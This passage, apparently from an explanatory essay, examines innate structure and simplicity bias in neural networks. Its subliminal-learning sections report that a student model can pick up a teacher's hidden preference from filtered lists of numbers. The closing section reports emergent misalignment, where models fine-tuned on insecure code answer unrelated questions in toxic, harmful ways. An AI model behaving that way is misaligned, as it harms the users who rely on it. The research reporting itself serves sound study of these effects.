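Rothschild claims only this much for empiricism. He accepts that networks learn from far more data than any person encounters, that their architectures shape what they learn, and that people may well have domain-specific biases about number, space or other minds. All of these are compatible with a general learning mechanism.

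### Marcus and Buckner

Marcus writes the whole dispute as a formula:

cognition = *f*(*a*, *r*, *k*, *e*)

Here *a* stands for innate algorithms, *r* for innate formats of representation, *k* for innate knowledge and *e* for experience. A true blank slate would have *r* and *k* at zero and *a* at a minimum, such as a rule for adjusting weights. He cites the no-free-lunch theorem to show that *a* cannot be zero.

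Marcus thinks artificial intelligence needs much more innate structure than the minimum. In a 2017 debate with Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, he listed ten things that might be built in, including representations of objects, causality, places and paths, and the weighing of costs against benefits. LeCun said that none of the ten had to be innate. The list comes mostly from studies of infants and Marcus's own work on symbols, and he admits that the case for it is weaker than his case against blank slates. He also notes that nobody had searched systematically for the kinds of innate structure that help across many problems.

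Buckner objects that hardly any empiricist has ever fit the formula. The philosopher W. V. Quine remarked that even the most radical behaviourists were cheerfully "up to [their] neck in innate mechanisms", since an animal without needs, senses or reflexes has nothing to associate. Buckner's own moderate empiricism allows a rich innate structure, as long as it consists of general faculties and not of concepts or theories. *Imagination is a Powerful Deceiver* (2025), a critical commentary on his book, reports that he calls this "Domain General Modular Architecture". The modules are separate parts of the mind with different functions, but none is reserved for a single subject.

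Buckner and Marcus both reject the blank slate. Marcus would build in a representation of objects, while Buckner would build in general capacities that a learner could use to acquire one. Buckner proposes settling the matter by building and comparing agents of both kinds. That would be a good test of which design works, but it would not show which design evolution gave to children, because a network can succeed without innate concepts by training on far more data than a child gets.

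### Convolution

The clearest candidate for innate structure in a network is a constraint on its architecture. Suppose a layer takes an image of 32 × 32 dots and produces another of the same size. A *dense* layer, in which every output dot can depend on every input dot, would have 1,024 × 1,024 = 1,048,576 weights.

A *convolutional* layer computes each output dot from a small patch of the input, say 3 × 3 dots, and uses the same nine weights for every patch. These nine weights form a *filter*, which slides over the whole image. The dense layer could do the same job if 8,836 of its weights took the right nine values in the right places and the other 1,039,740 were zero. But most settings of its weights don't have this pattern, and only training could produce it.

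Sharing the weights guarantees a property called *equivariance*. If *f* is the layer, *x* an image and T an operation that shifts an image by some distance, then

*f*(T*x*) = T*f*(*x*)

That is, if we shift the image and then apply the layer, we get the same result as if we apply the layer and then shift its output. A row of dots is enough to see why. Let the filter subtract each dot's brightness from that of its right-hand neighbour, so that output *i* is *x*ᵢ₊₁ − *x*ᵢ. The row 0, 0, 9, 9, 9, 9 gives 0, 9, 0, 0, 0, with the 9 marking an edge. Shift the row one place to the right and it becomes 0, 0, 0, 9, 9, 9, which gives 0, 0, 9, 0, 0. The response has moved one place too. It must do so, because the filter performs the same subtraction everywhere. (At the borders of an image the condition can fail, since dots move out of the picture.)

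A network often also needs *invariance*, meaning that its answer stays the same when the image shifts. It can get this by taking the largest response in the filter's output, wherever it occurs. Once such a network has learned to detect an edge on the left, it also detects one on the right, while a dense network would have to learn the two separately.

Convolution is a restriction bias that is present before any training, but it isn't knowledge of anything in particular. A filter with random weights cannot recognise a cat. Convolution only guarantees that whatever the filter comes to detect in one place, it will also detect in others. By the test above, it is a means of learning. Marcus calls it the prior that has made deep learning work, and quotes LeCun's early view that "generalization goes up" with the amount of built-in knowledge.

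### Replacing structure with data

LeCun's rule has turned out to depend on how much data there is. Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, trained transformers that cut an image into square patches and process them rather like the words of a sentence. Attention can link any patch to any other, and nothing in the design fixes which patches are neighbours.

Vision transformers trained only on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million labelled photographs, did a few percentage points worse than convolutional networks of similar size. They caught up when pretrained on 14 million images, and with about 300 million, the largest transformers beat the best convolutional networks. In training, the transformers also learned some of the structure that their designers had left out. The numbers that mark each image patch's position began without any spatial order but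 became more alike for patches close together in the image.

As learning theory predicts, enough examples more than made up for the missing restriction. This counts against inferring innate structure from success alone, since two networks can recognise cats equally well when one started with the relevant structure and the other learned it. The transformer also had some built-in structure, since it applied the same weights to every patch.

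### Subliminal learning

Starting weights are a less obvious candidate, because they are usually random, but Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) found a way in which they matter, in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*. In the basic experiment, as described in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), researchers instruct a teacher model to be obsessed with cats and have it continue lists of numbers such as "845, 778, 982". They remove anything that refers to the trait and fine-tune a student model on the numbers. The student still sometimes comes to prefer cats, an effect that Cloud and colleagues call *subliminal learning*.

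They also reported that it largely failed when teacher and student came from different base models, and they proved a theorem that suggests why. In outline, with both models starting from the same weights:

1. The teacher takes one small step of gradient descent on its own task. If *g* is the gradient of its loss, its weights change by Δ = −ε*g*, where ε is a small positive number.
2. This also changes its outputs on unrelated inputs. To a first approximation they change by *J*Δ, where *J* is a table of how fast each output changes with each weight.
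3. The student takes one step towards the teacher's new outputs on the unrelated inputs. Its weights change by α*J*ᵀ*J*Δ, where α is positive and *J*ᵀ is the same table with rows and columns exchanged.
4. The effect of that step on the teacher's loss is approximately *g* · α*J*ᵀ*J*Δ = −(α/ε)|*J*Δ|². A square cannot be negative, so the loss falls or, to this approximation, stays the same.

So the student gets better at the teacher's task, or at least no worse, without seeing that task. The shared starting point matters because it gives both models the same *J*, and because their outputs then differ only as a result of the teacher's training.

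A toy example shows what goes wrong when a student network's fixed multipliers differ from its teacher's. The teacher has one adjustable weight, *w*, which starts at 1. It multiplies *w* by 3 to get its main output and by 2 to get a side output. Training on the main task raises *w* to 1.2, so the outputs become 3.6 and 2.4. A student that starts out identical to the teacher is then trained only to produce a side output of 2.4. It must move *w* to 1.2, which makes its main output 3.6 as well. A second student differs only in multiplying *w* by −2 for its side output. To produce 2.4, it must move *w* to −1.2, which makes its main output −3.6.

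In *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, Li, Ying and colleagues (2026) analyse a larger version that Cloud and colleagues introduced. The teacher learns to recognise handwritten digits and also has side outputs that nobody trains. The student learns to copy only the side outputs, on images of pure noise, and afterwards recognises digits far better than chance. Li and colleagues derive a result like the one above for two separate sets of outputs that depend on the same earlier layers. They also show that a student with very few side outputs to copy learns less. Both theorems are exact only for single, tiny steps, and only part of the guarantee holds over a long training run.

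### Whether a shared start is necessary

Later experiments show that a shared start helps a great deal but is not strictly necessary. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, used small language models from the Pythia family, which let them vary the random starting weights and the order of the pretraining data separately. They counted the students whose preference for the target animal came out higher than that of every control student:

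| What teacher and student shared | Students above every control | Median gain among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weights and data order | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Starting weights only | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Data order only | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

The gains in the last row are small but occur much more often than they would by chance. In another model family, OLMo, students that shared only a pretraining corpus with the teacher gained slightly more than those that shared only starting weights. Identical models had no consistent advantage when the student learned from the teacher's full probabilities for each next word instead of from numbers the teacher had written.

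Other groups disagree about whether number lists allow transfer between different models. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer in either direction between a Qwen model and an OLMo model. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that a Llama student named cats in a few percent of its answers after training on a Qwen teacher's numbers, up from none in 1,000 before training. A Qwen student trained on the same data named them in 57 to 80%. The experiment had only one run per setting, but its results match Tang and colleagues' conclusion that transfer between different models is possible and usually weak.

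The student gets the cat preference from the teacher, so the preference itself is not innate. The innate part is more like the ability to decode that preference from the numbers. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that this requires the two models to have the same internal links between a preference and a slight shift in the numbers.

In language models, the shared starting point that allows this transfer is also mostly learned. Tang and colleagues repeated the experiment with copies of a model saved at successive points in pretraining. Teacher and student shared everything, including their random initial weights, yet transfer through numbers stayed weak until it rose sharply late in pretraining. The starting point that matters in language models is therefore the pretrained model. Only the digit experiment relies on a shared set of untrained random weights.

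### Whether training erases the start

For starting weights to count as innate structure, some of their influence should survive training. Das, Beneventano and colleagues tested this in *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) by varying the size of an image classifier's random starting weights, with the largest 25 times the smallest. With plain gradient descent in small steps, every version got more than 99.5% of the training images right. Accuracy on test images, however, ranged from 85.0% for the smallest starting weights to 58.6% for the largest. Training for 5,000 passes through the data instead of 300 left the gap almost unchanged.

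With Adam, a widely used variant of gradient descent that adjusts the step size for each weight, the gap shrank to 4.3 percentage points. With the standard recipe for such networks, which uses larger steps and weight decay, the gap disappeared and test accuracy rose to 94.2%. For the same architecture and images, then, the training method determined how much the starting weights mattered. Das and colleagues conclude that the methods that help a network generalise are the ones that erase the influence of its starting weights.

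Das and colleagues varied only the overall size of the weights, in one kind of network on one set of small images. A particular random draw of weights can have lasting effects that this test would miss, as Liska and colleagues' experiment on combining functions showed. Das and colleagues themselves cite studies in which the random starting weights affect how language models turn out.

*Making Transformers Logical* (Ma, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) directly compares the two places where structure can be built in. One of its tasks is to multiply two inputs, each either 1 or −1. Suppose training covers every case except −1 × −1. The formula *x* + *y* − 1 gives the right answer in the three training cases, but in the fourth it gives −3 instead of 1. Transformers tend to learn such simple sums, and an ordinary one got none of the unseen cases right.

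The researchers then gave the network a hint about which inputs belong together. When they put the hint in the starting weights for attention, training erased it and the network still scored 0% on unseen cases. The network scored 100% when they put the hint in a *mask*, a separate set of numbers added to the attention scores. Training could have changed the mask too, but left it mostly intact. The contrast was less clear on a task with three-way products, where one method of setting the starting weights averaged 59%, with wide variation between runs.

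A mask also helped with ordinary addition. Trained on 0.4% of all pairs of three-digit numbers, a standard transformer got about 1% of the remaining sums right, while one whose mask linked the matching digits got 60%. The designers had built part of the method for adding into the mask. This makes the mask much closer than convolution to the innate structure that nativists attribute to people, because it serves one subject and supplies something the few training examples did not.

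### Solving a problem without earlier training

Untrained networks that attempt a problem are a rough counterpart to the untaught boy in the *Meno*. In *Untrained neural networks can demonstrate memorization-independent abstract reasoning*, Barak and Loewenstein (2024) gave random networks puzzles like those in intelligence tests. Each puzzle shows five images of simple shapes in which one feature changes regularly. For example, the shapes may get steadily larger while their colour and arrangement vary at random. The network has to pick the next image from four options.

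The network started each puzzle with fresh random weights. It turned each image into a single number, and ten optimisation steps adjusted the weights to make this number change by a constant amount from one image to the next across the five. The researchers then took the option that best continued the series. The networks chose correctly 58% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, and were almost perfect on some puzzles without distracting features.

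These networks were untrained only in the sense that they had no earlier training. They did learn, from the five images in front of them. But they cannot have remembered similar puzzles, so whatever else they used was built in. Barak and Loewenstein tracked some of it down by removing or freezing parts:

| Change to the network | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 58% |
| Convolutional layers left at their random weights | 57% |
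| Convolutional layers removed | 48% |
| Later, dense layers left at their random weights | 34% |

Random convolutional filters worked as well as adjusted ones. They already responded differently to large and small or light and dark shapes, and the later layers only had to amplify the responses that varied with the series. Both this unlearned structure and ten steps of learning contributed to the result.

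The researchers also built in the assumption that something in the images changes regularly, by designing the optimisation to find such a change. This was a large hint, comparable to Socrates drawing the diagonal, but the network still had to find out which feature was changing.

### AlphaZero's blank slate

DeepMind's 2017 paper on AlphaGo Zero, *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge*, describes a program that reached superhuman strength by playing against itself, "starting *tabula rasa*", or from a blank slate. AlphaZero extended the method to chess and shogi. Marcus replies with a list of what the programmers had put in:

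- the rules of the game and the layout of the board
- *Monte Carlo tree search*, a procedure that explores moves and countermoves and keeps statistics on how they turn out
- convolutional layers, which let the network recognise a pattern of stones wherever it occurs
- for AlphaGo Zero, a way of using the fact that a Go position keeps its value when someone rotates or reflects the board

The programmers left the last item out for chess, where it would be false because pawns move in only one direction. That choice required knowledge of the games. Marcus contrasts this with DeepMind's earlier program for Atari video games, which received only the picture, the score and the possible joystick moves, with no rules and no tree search. He suspects that the Atari program would have failed at Go, and infers that AlphaGo Zero owed part of its strength to the additional structure, but he had no test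 of the Atari program on Go to support this.

Marcus's list is accurate and rules out a blank slate, but it does not show that each item was necessary. In 2020 DeepMind published MuZero, which equalled AlphaZero at chess and shogi, slightly surpassed it at Go and also played Atari games. MuZero was not given the rules, although the programmers still told it which moves were legal in the current position. It learned its own model of the game and used that to search ahead. Learning could therefore replace most of the built-in rules. MuZero kept tree search and convolution, so Marcus's argument still holds for those two.

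DeepMind's claim is partly right, because AlphaZero learned without human games, and nobody told it which openings are good or what a strong position looks like. Its innate knowledge was the rules, which a beginner can read in a few minutes, and from them it learned strategy that experts had not found in centuries of play.

### Which of these count as innate

The accounts give different verdicts on the same candidates:

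| Candidate | Present in the normal course (Stich) | Unexplained by training (Samuels) | Insensitive to the data (Ariew) | Specific to one subject (Margolis and Laurence) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolution | yes | yes | yes | no, it suits images, boards and other grids |
| Random starting weights | no, they differ between copies | yes | only under some training methods | no |
| The mask for addition | yes | yes | largely | yes |
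| AlphaZero's rules | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| AlphaZero's tree search | yes | yes | yes | partly, it suits planning |
| Edge detectors | yes | no | largely | partly, they serve vision |

A weakness of Stich's and Ariew's accounts is that edge detectors largely count as innate under both, although the networks learned them from photographs. Samuels's account works best for networks because it depends on whether training explains a feature, which engineers can find out. His requirement about normal development also deals sensibly with random weights. Training doesn't explain them, but they vary by chance from copy to copy, and in that respect they are more like a birthmark than an instinct.

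However, Samuels's account doesn't cover how much an innate feature contributes. A network's number of layers and the size of its training steps are primitive too, so if nativists claimed only innateness in this sense, they would be right about every network. The two sides disagree over Margolis and Laurence's question, and most of the structure in these networks falls on the empiricist side. Convolution and attention, for example, are general devices that engineers use for many subjects. The mask for addition and the rules of Go fall on the nativist side.

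Of the six, only AlphaZero's rules are innate knowledge rather than a means of acquiring it. Before its first game, the program could already identify the legal moves, but not which of them were good.

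## Why networks favour simple functions, and whether that explains generalisation

Even with convolution, attention and other built-in structure, a large network can represent a vast number of functions that fit its training examples. Most of these functions give wrong outputs for nearly all other inputs, yet trained networks tend to end up with one of the few that generalise. A popular explanation is that networks are biased towards simple functions, and that the functions people want them to learn happen to be simple.

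### Networks that can memorise noise

An experiment by Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, made this puzzle hard to ignore. They trained a convolutional network with about 1.65 million weights on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories such as cats and trucks, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. Then they replaced every training label with a random one, so that a cat might be labelled a truck, and trained the network again with the same settings.

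| Labels | Accuracy on training images | Accuracy on test images |
|---|---|---|
| True | 100% | 86% |
| Random | 100% | 10%, the same as guessing |

The network took only a few times longer to memorise 50,000 meaningless labels than to learn the real ones. It could also fit labels to images of pure noise. On ImageNet, a similar network learned 95% of more than a million random labels drawn from 1,000 categories. Zhang and colleagues also proved that a suitable two-layer network with 2*n* + *d* weights can fit any labels for *n* examples, where *d* is the number of input values per example. For their CIFAR-10 images, that is about 102,000 weights, a sixteenth as many as the convolutional network had.

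This undermines the most obvious explanation of the 86%. Learning theory guarantees that a learner with a small class of rules will generalise well, but a class that contains a perfect fit for any set of labels is far too large for the guarantee to apply. Sterkenburg and colleagues point out that training isn't confined to a small, well-behaved part of the class either, since the same procedure easily reached the functions that memorised the random labels.

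Nor does the preference come mainly from the tricks that engineers use to prevent overfitting. The network in the table had none of the usual ones. Adding weight decay and randomly cropped copies of the images raised its test accuracy only from 86% to 89%. That is a useful improvement, but most of the generalisation was there already. (The small addition network was different, since it never grokked without weight decay or something like it.)

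Sterkenburg and colleagues call it *benign interpolation* when a learner fits its training data perfectly and still generalises. They also describe a related finding by Belkin and colleagues, who tested several kinds of learner at increasing sizes. The test error fell and then rose, as the classical theory of overfitting predicts, until the learner was just large enough to fit every training example. Beyond that size the error fell again, sometimes below its earlier minimum. This *double descent* is odd if size causes overfitting, because larger learners can fit the training data in more ways that generalise badly.

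According to *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020), the weights of a network trained on random labels still come to line up with the main ways its images vary, and this can help when the network later trains on real labels.

### The smallest weights that fit

Zhang and colleagues looked for the missing preference in gradient descent itself, using models simple enough to analyse exactly. Two weights are enough to show the idea. Suppose a network computes

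output = *w*₁ × *x*₁ + *w*₂ × *x*₂

and has one training example, with inputs 2 and 1 and a correct output of 5. Any pair of weights for which 2*w*₁ + *w*₂ = 5 fits this example, so there are infinitely many solutions, and they disagree about other inputs:

| *w*₁ | *w*₂ | Output for inputs 2 and 1 | Output for inputs 1 and 3 | Norm, √(*w*₁² + *w*₂²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 | 15 | 5 |
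| 3 | −1 | 5 | 0 | 3.16 |
| 2.5 | 0 | 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 2.24 |

The *norm* in the last column measures the overall size of the weights. If both weights start at 0, the output is 0 and the error is −5. With squared error as the loss, the gradient for each weight is 2 × error × its input, which gives −20 and −10. With a step size of 0.05, the first step moves the weights to 1 and 0.5, and the output to 2.5. The next step moves the weights to 1.5 and 0.75. Each step halves the error, and the weights approach 2 and 1.

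This solution has the smallest norm of all. Every solution has the form (2 + *t*, 1 − 2*t*) for some number *t*, and the squares of its weights add up to 5 + 5*t*², which is smallest when *t* is 0. Gradient descent reaches this solution because every step changes the weights in proportion to the inputs, 2 and 1. Weights that start at zero therefore stay in that proportion, and only one pair in that proportion fits. With more examples, the same reasoning shows that gradient descent ends at the smallest weights that fit them all. This preference for small weights comes from the procedure and the starting point, not from the loss.

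The result depends on the starting weights as well as the training procedure. If the weights start at 1 and −2 instead, the output is again 0, the same steps follow, and training ends at 3 and −1. Plain gradient descent never removes the part of the starting weights that doesn't affect the output on the training example. This fits Das and colleagues' finding that large starting weights led to worse test accuracy in image classifiers trained with plain gradient descent.

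The result holds exactly only for models like this one, whose output is a weighted sum. Zhang and colleagues concluded that even in these models, a small norm explains only a very small part of generalisation. They used such a model to find the smallest-norm fit to a set of handwritten digits, and it misread only 1.2% of the test digits. When they first passed the images through a standard set of filters, the error halved to 0.6%, even though the norm of the weights rose from about 220 to 390.

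### What random weights compute

A network's weights are only a means of computing a function, and two very different sets of weights can compute the same one. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, therefore asked which functions a network prefers. (Occam's razor is the maxim that one should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence.)

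The problem is small enough that every possible function can be counted. The network receives seven inputs, each 0 or 1, and answers 0 or 1. There are 2⁷ = 128 possible input combinations, and a function assigns an answer to each, so it can be written as a string of 128 binary digits. There are therefore 2¹²⁸ possible functions, or about 3 × 10³⁸. If the network trains on half of the combinations, 2⁶⁴ functions still fit, which is about 18 billion billion. This is a larger version of the oatmeal problem, and a learner that picks at random among the functions that fit does no better than chance on the other half.

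To measure the network's preference before any training, Mingard and colleagues gave it random weights, ran it on all 128 inputs and recorded which function it expressed. They did this 100 million times. The chance that random weights express a function *f* is its *prior*, P(*f*). Some functions turned up again and again, and these were simple. If all functions were equally likely, practically none would have turned up twice.

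Simplicity here means low *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a string. A short program can print "01" 64 times. For the results of 128 coin tosses, there is usually no program much shorter than one that contains the whole string. No general method can calculate this length exactly, so the researchers estimated it with a compression measure that gives low values to repetitive strings. Writing K(*f*) for the estimate, they report that

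P(*f*) ≲ 2^(−*a*K(*f*) + *b*)

where *a* and *b* are constants. The formula sets a ceiling. A complex function is never common, although some simple functions may be rare too. If *a* is 1, each extra unit of complexity halves the ceiling.

The prior has to fall this steeply because complex functions are so much more numerous. The number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K. If each had a prior of about 2^(−K), the two factors would cancel, and the network would be about as likely to express a function of complexity 10 as one of complexity 100. If the prior fell only half as fast, as 2^(−K/2), functions of complexity 100 would together be 2⁴⁵, or about 35 trillion, times as likely as those of complexity 10. A network can therefore strongly favour any single simple function over any single complex one and still be overwhelmingly likely to express a complex one.

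### Weakening the preference

Earlier studies had found the same preference but could not easily change it, so some other property of networks might have been responsible for their success. Mingard and colleagues got round this by using units that apply *tanh*, a curve that squeezes every number into the range from −1 to 1. When the random starting weights of such a network are more widely spread, its preference for simple functions weakens. (With units that replace negative sums with zero, known as ReLUs, the spread makes hardly any difference.)

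They compared a network whose starting weights had a standard deviation of 1 with one whose starting weights had a standard deviation of 8. In the first, the higher probability of each simple function nearly cancelled the larger number of complex ones, so the network was about equally likely to express a function at any level of complexity. In the second, the simplest functions were still about 10²⁵ times more likely than the average function, but this was not enough to outweigh the number of complex ones.

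The researchers trained both networks on 64 inputs until they got every one right, then tested them on the other 64. They repeated this from 1,000 random starts for each target function. On simple targets, the network with the weaker bias towards simple functions generalised much worse and typically settled on functions more complex than the target. The other network usually settled on functions simpler than the target. Both networks did poorly on very complex targets, and the learner that picked at random stayed at chance on all targets.

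The networks had the same architecture and the same examples, and both fitted those examples perfectly, so this is good evidence that the preference made the difference. Widening the starting weights could also have disturbed training in some other way. To deal with this, Mingard and colleagues used Bayes' rule to predict which functions the trained networks should reach. For a function that fits the training set *S*, the rule gives

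P(*f* | *S*) = P(*f*) / P(*S*)

where P(*S*) is the combined prior of all the functions that fit. A function that does not fit gets zero. The examples therefore only eliminate functions, and the order of preference among the survivors is the same as before training. Predictions from this rule matched the main trends in the trained networks.

If this is right, gradient descent finds functions roughly as often as random weights would produce them, and the preference for simple functions comes from the architecture and the spread of the starting weights. Goldblum and colleagues take a similar view, and cite networks that generalised well when trained without gradients. But Das and colleagues found with image classifiers that the training method is sometimes important.

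Mingard and colleagues' account also explains how networks that generalise can still memorise random labels. They limited the complexity of the functions a learner could use, then gradually raised the limit. For a learner with no bias towards simple functions, errors grew steadily as more functions became available. For a network with a strong bias, raising the limit beyond the complexity of the target made little difference. Such a network can learn functions that memorise noise, but it seldom does so when a simpler function fits the data, and no simpler function fits random labels.

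### Whether real data are simple

A preference for simple functions helps only when the target is simple. By the no-free-lunch theorems, Mingard and colleagues' three learners would do equally badly on average across all 2¹²⁸ possible targets. Goldblum and colleagues therefore set out to show that the labels in real data sets are simple, by compressing them.

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images in ten equally common categories, so it takes about 3.3 bits to write down each label and about 166,000 bits to write down all of them. A trained network can shorten the list. If it gives the correct label a probability of 0.9, a standard code can store that label in −log₂ 0.9 bits, or about 0.15. Decoding the labels also requires the network, so the total must include the network's description. Even so, Goldblum and colleagues compressed the labels of CIFAR-10, and of most of the tabular datasets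 they tried, to well below their original length. They also proved that a network will almost certainly shorten random labels by no more than about the length of its own description. Real labels are therefore very unlike the typical case in Wolpert's average.

Their other experiments concern the networks' side of the match. They took tables of data on subjects such as flight delays and clicks on advertisements, turned each row into a small picture with one dot per column, and gave the pictures to convolutional networks. The networks did well even though neighbouring dots were unrelated, which made their built-in assumption that patterns can shift across an image useless.

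Goldblum and colleagues also measured how likely GPT-3, a large language model from 2020, was to produce number sequences generated by short formulas such as (2 + *i*) × *i*, which gives 0, 3, 8, 15 and so on. The probability fell exponentially as the formula grew longer, and larger versions of GPT-3 favoured simple sequences more strongly than smaller ones.

GPT-2, an earlier model, also tended to generate simple, repetitive sequences when its weights were random, before any training. Pretraining on text, which contains plenty of regular sequences, strengthened this tendency but did not create it. An untrained network therefore has a built-in preference that is not about any particular subject, much as an empiricist would expect of an innate means of learning.

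### The missing theorem

Sterkenburg and colleagues accept that networks may favour certain functions but deny that calling this a preference for simplicity explains why networks generalise. In the classical theory, a *class* of rules is simple if it has few ways of fitting arbitrary labels, and theorems show that the training error of a rule from such a class is a good estimate of its error on new cases. The new explanations concern the simplicity of the *single function* the network learns, and Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no comparable theorem that links this to generalisation.

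The two kinds of simplicity do not always occur together. In a list of 1,000 rules, each a long table of random labels, every rule is complicated, but the classical guarantee still applies in full because the list is short. The curves sin(*αx*) differ only in the number *α*, and each has a very short formula, yet as a class they can label any number of suitably chosen points in every possible way.

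The simplicity of a single function also depends on the language used to describe it. Someone could design a programming language in which one symbol prints a particular jumble of 128 digits, while "01" repeated 64 times needs a long program. The *invariance theorem* limits this dependence. Any general-purpose language can imitate any other, so the Kolmogorov complexities that two such languages assign to a string differ by at most a constant, roughly the length of the program that does the imitating. The constant matters less as strings get longer. But for any given string, Sterkenburg notes, a suitable choice of languages can make the difference as large as one likes. Strings of 128 digits are short enough for this to be a serious worry.

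Mingard and colleagues' estimate also depends on a choice, because they had to pick an order in which to list the 128 inputs. They report similar results with other measures of complexity, which is reassuring, but all these measures may share the assumptions that people find natural.

The argument about languages casts more doubt on calling the favoured functions "simple" than on the experiment itself. We can count how often random weights express a function without using Kolmogorov complexity. Networks still start with a strong bias towards certain functions, and they do well when the target is one of them. Why so many real problems have such targets remains unexplained.

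The bound for a learner with a prior, which Goldblum and colleagues use, covers single functions, so it is also a little too strong to say that no theorem does. Suppose each extra bit in a function's description halves its prior weight. With 50,000 examples and 95% confidence, a function that takes 1,000 bits to describe has a true error at most about 8 percentage points above its training error. For a function that takes 100,000 bits, the margin is 83 points. Someone who finds a short function that fits the data therefore has good reason to trust it on new cases, as long as they come from the same source.

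Sterkenburg and colleagues reply that such bounds are tight only when the functions that fit are compressible under the chosen prior, which is an assumption about the problem. They are right, because the bound would hold equally well for a prior based on the perverse language with a symbol for one jumble of digits. The bound is tighter when the prior, chosen in advance, favours functions that turn out to fit, whether or not anyone would call them simple. It explains why a compressible fit can be trusted, but it doesn't explain why the problem had one.

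### Why networks and data might match

The boldest reply is that the world itself is simple. Sterkenburg and colleagues discuss a proposal by the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen to make it a basic principle of reasoning that simpler propositions are more likely to be laws of nature. They object that the success of machine learning might be evidence that the world is simple, but this reply uses the world's simplicity to explain that success. The objection does not by itself defeat the reply, since a hypothesis can explain the facts that support it. The greater weakness is that "the world is simple" is too vague to predict which problems will be hard for networks.

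A more modest suggestion is that people make the data simple. When they choose the categories, collect the examples and put them into a standard form, they may leave patterns that a network can find. This is plausible for labelled photographs, but less so for internet text, which nobody arranged to train networks.

The third possibility is to give up on a general principle and explain each kind of data separately. The philosophers Robert Batterman and James Woodward do this for photographs of natural scenes, arguing that the pixels are correlated in particular ways at every scale and that deep networks are well suited to finding these correlations. Sterkenburg and colleagues call such local explanations something of a retreat. But this approach looks like the most promising of the replies, because it implies that the networks' usual preference will suit some tasks and not others, which researchers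 can test.

### Tasks that the usual preference does not suit

In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested this by changing the *activation function*, the fixed operation that each unit applies to its sum. Earlier work had traced much of the preference for simple functions to ReLUs. They replaced ReLUs with a curve through about 50 adjustable points. They used one procedure to train fresh networks with a given curve, and another to adjust the curve so that the networks did better on examples held back from training. The networks' preference could therefore differ from task to task.

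The new curves barely improved image classification. When the search started from a ReLU, it ended very close to the GeLU, a smoothed version that engineers already use widely. Through years of trial and error, researchers seem to have already found a curve that suits image classification, the task they test on most.

The researchers then gave networks the same images but had them output the category as a number, such as 7 for a picture of a seven. Networks with the usual units did worse on this task, and the new curves clearly helped. The improved networks computed more complex functions, in the sense that their output rose and fell more along a straight path from one training input to another.

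Tables of data gave a similar result. In a table, a small change, such as moving to the next day of the week, can abruptly alter the correct answer. Ordinary networks often do worse on tables than *decision trees*, programs that reach an answer through a series of yes-or-no questions. Across 16 data sets, networks with the new curves closed this gap. Networks can learn from tables, as Goldblum and colleagues argued, but a preference for less simple functions lets them learn more.

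Teney, Jiang and colleagues later made similar changes to transformers in *Can Transformers Really Do It All?* (2026). The gains were large on small algorithmic tasks. For example, learning to add four-digit numbers took a third to a half of the usual training time. But a design tuned for one task often did worse than an ordinary transformer on another. The gains on English text and computer code were small but carried over from one data set to the next. The standard transformer looks like a compromise that does fairly well at language and badly at arithmetic.

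Even where a preference for simple functions suits the task, it can pick out the wrong simple function. Suppose a network has to tell water birds from land birds, and most of the water birds in its training photographs have water behind them. "Look for water" is a simpler rule than anything about beaks and feet. In *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) argue that the choice depends on the number of examples. They treat learning as compression, with a total cost for each rule:

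total cost = bits to describe the rule + number of examples × extra bits per label that the rule's errors cost

As an invented example, suppose the water rule takes 100 bits to describe and needs 0.5 extra bits per label, while a rule about the birds' bodies takes 1,000 bits and needs 0.1 extra bits per label. With 1,000 examples, the water rule has the smaller total, at 600 bits against 1,100. The totals are equal at 2,250 examples, and beyond that the rule about bodies has the smaller total.

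More data can also do harm. Suppose each photographer leaves a characteristic mark on the pictures and tends to photograph one sort of bird. A rule that memorises all the marks is long, so a preference for simplicity at first keeps the network from learning it. As the number of pictures grows, the rule's better fit to them may outweigh its length, and a network that adopts it will fail on pictures by anyone new. Marty and colleagues report that networks trained on images of digits, with added colours and watermarks, switched between rules in the order the theory predicts.

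### When the broader lesson is easier to learn

Fine-tuned language models sometimes generalise in ways nobody intended. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to answer programming requests with code containing security holes. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts that the models then responded in toxic and harmful ways to ordinary questions unrelated to code. GPT-4o and a Qwen coding model showed this *emergent misalignment* most strongly.

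The effect appeared in a minority of answers. According to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), Betley and colleagues counted 20% of answers as misaligned on eight questions they selected, and 6% on a set of 48 they fixed in advance. When they presented the same insecure code as material for a security course, most of the effect disappeared, so the code alone was not the cause. Other kinds of training can also produce the effect. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that fine-tuning a Llama model on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from zero to about 41%.

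At least two lessons fit the training examples equally well. One is to write insecure code and otherwise behave as before, and the other is to be harmful in general. The examples contain only code, so they cannot rule out either lesson, just as the SCAN examples could not establish what "jump twice" means. The general lesson may be easier for a network to learn because it needs no exception for everything that is not code, although the narrow lesson seems simpler to a person because it is exactly what the examples show.

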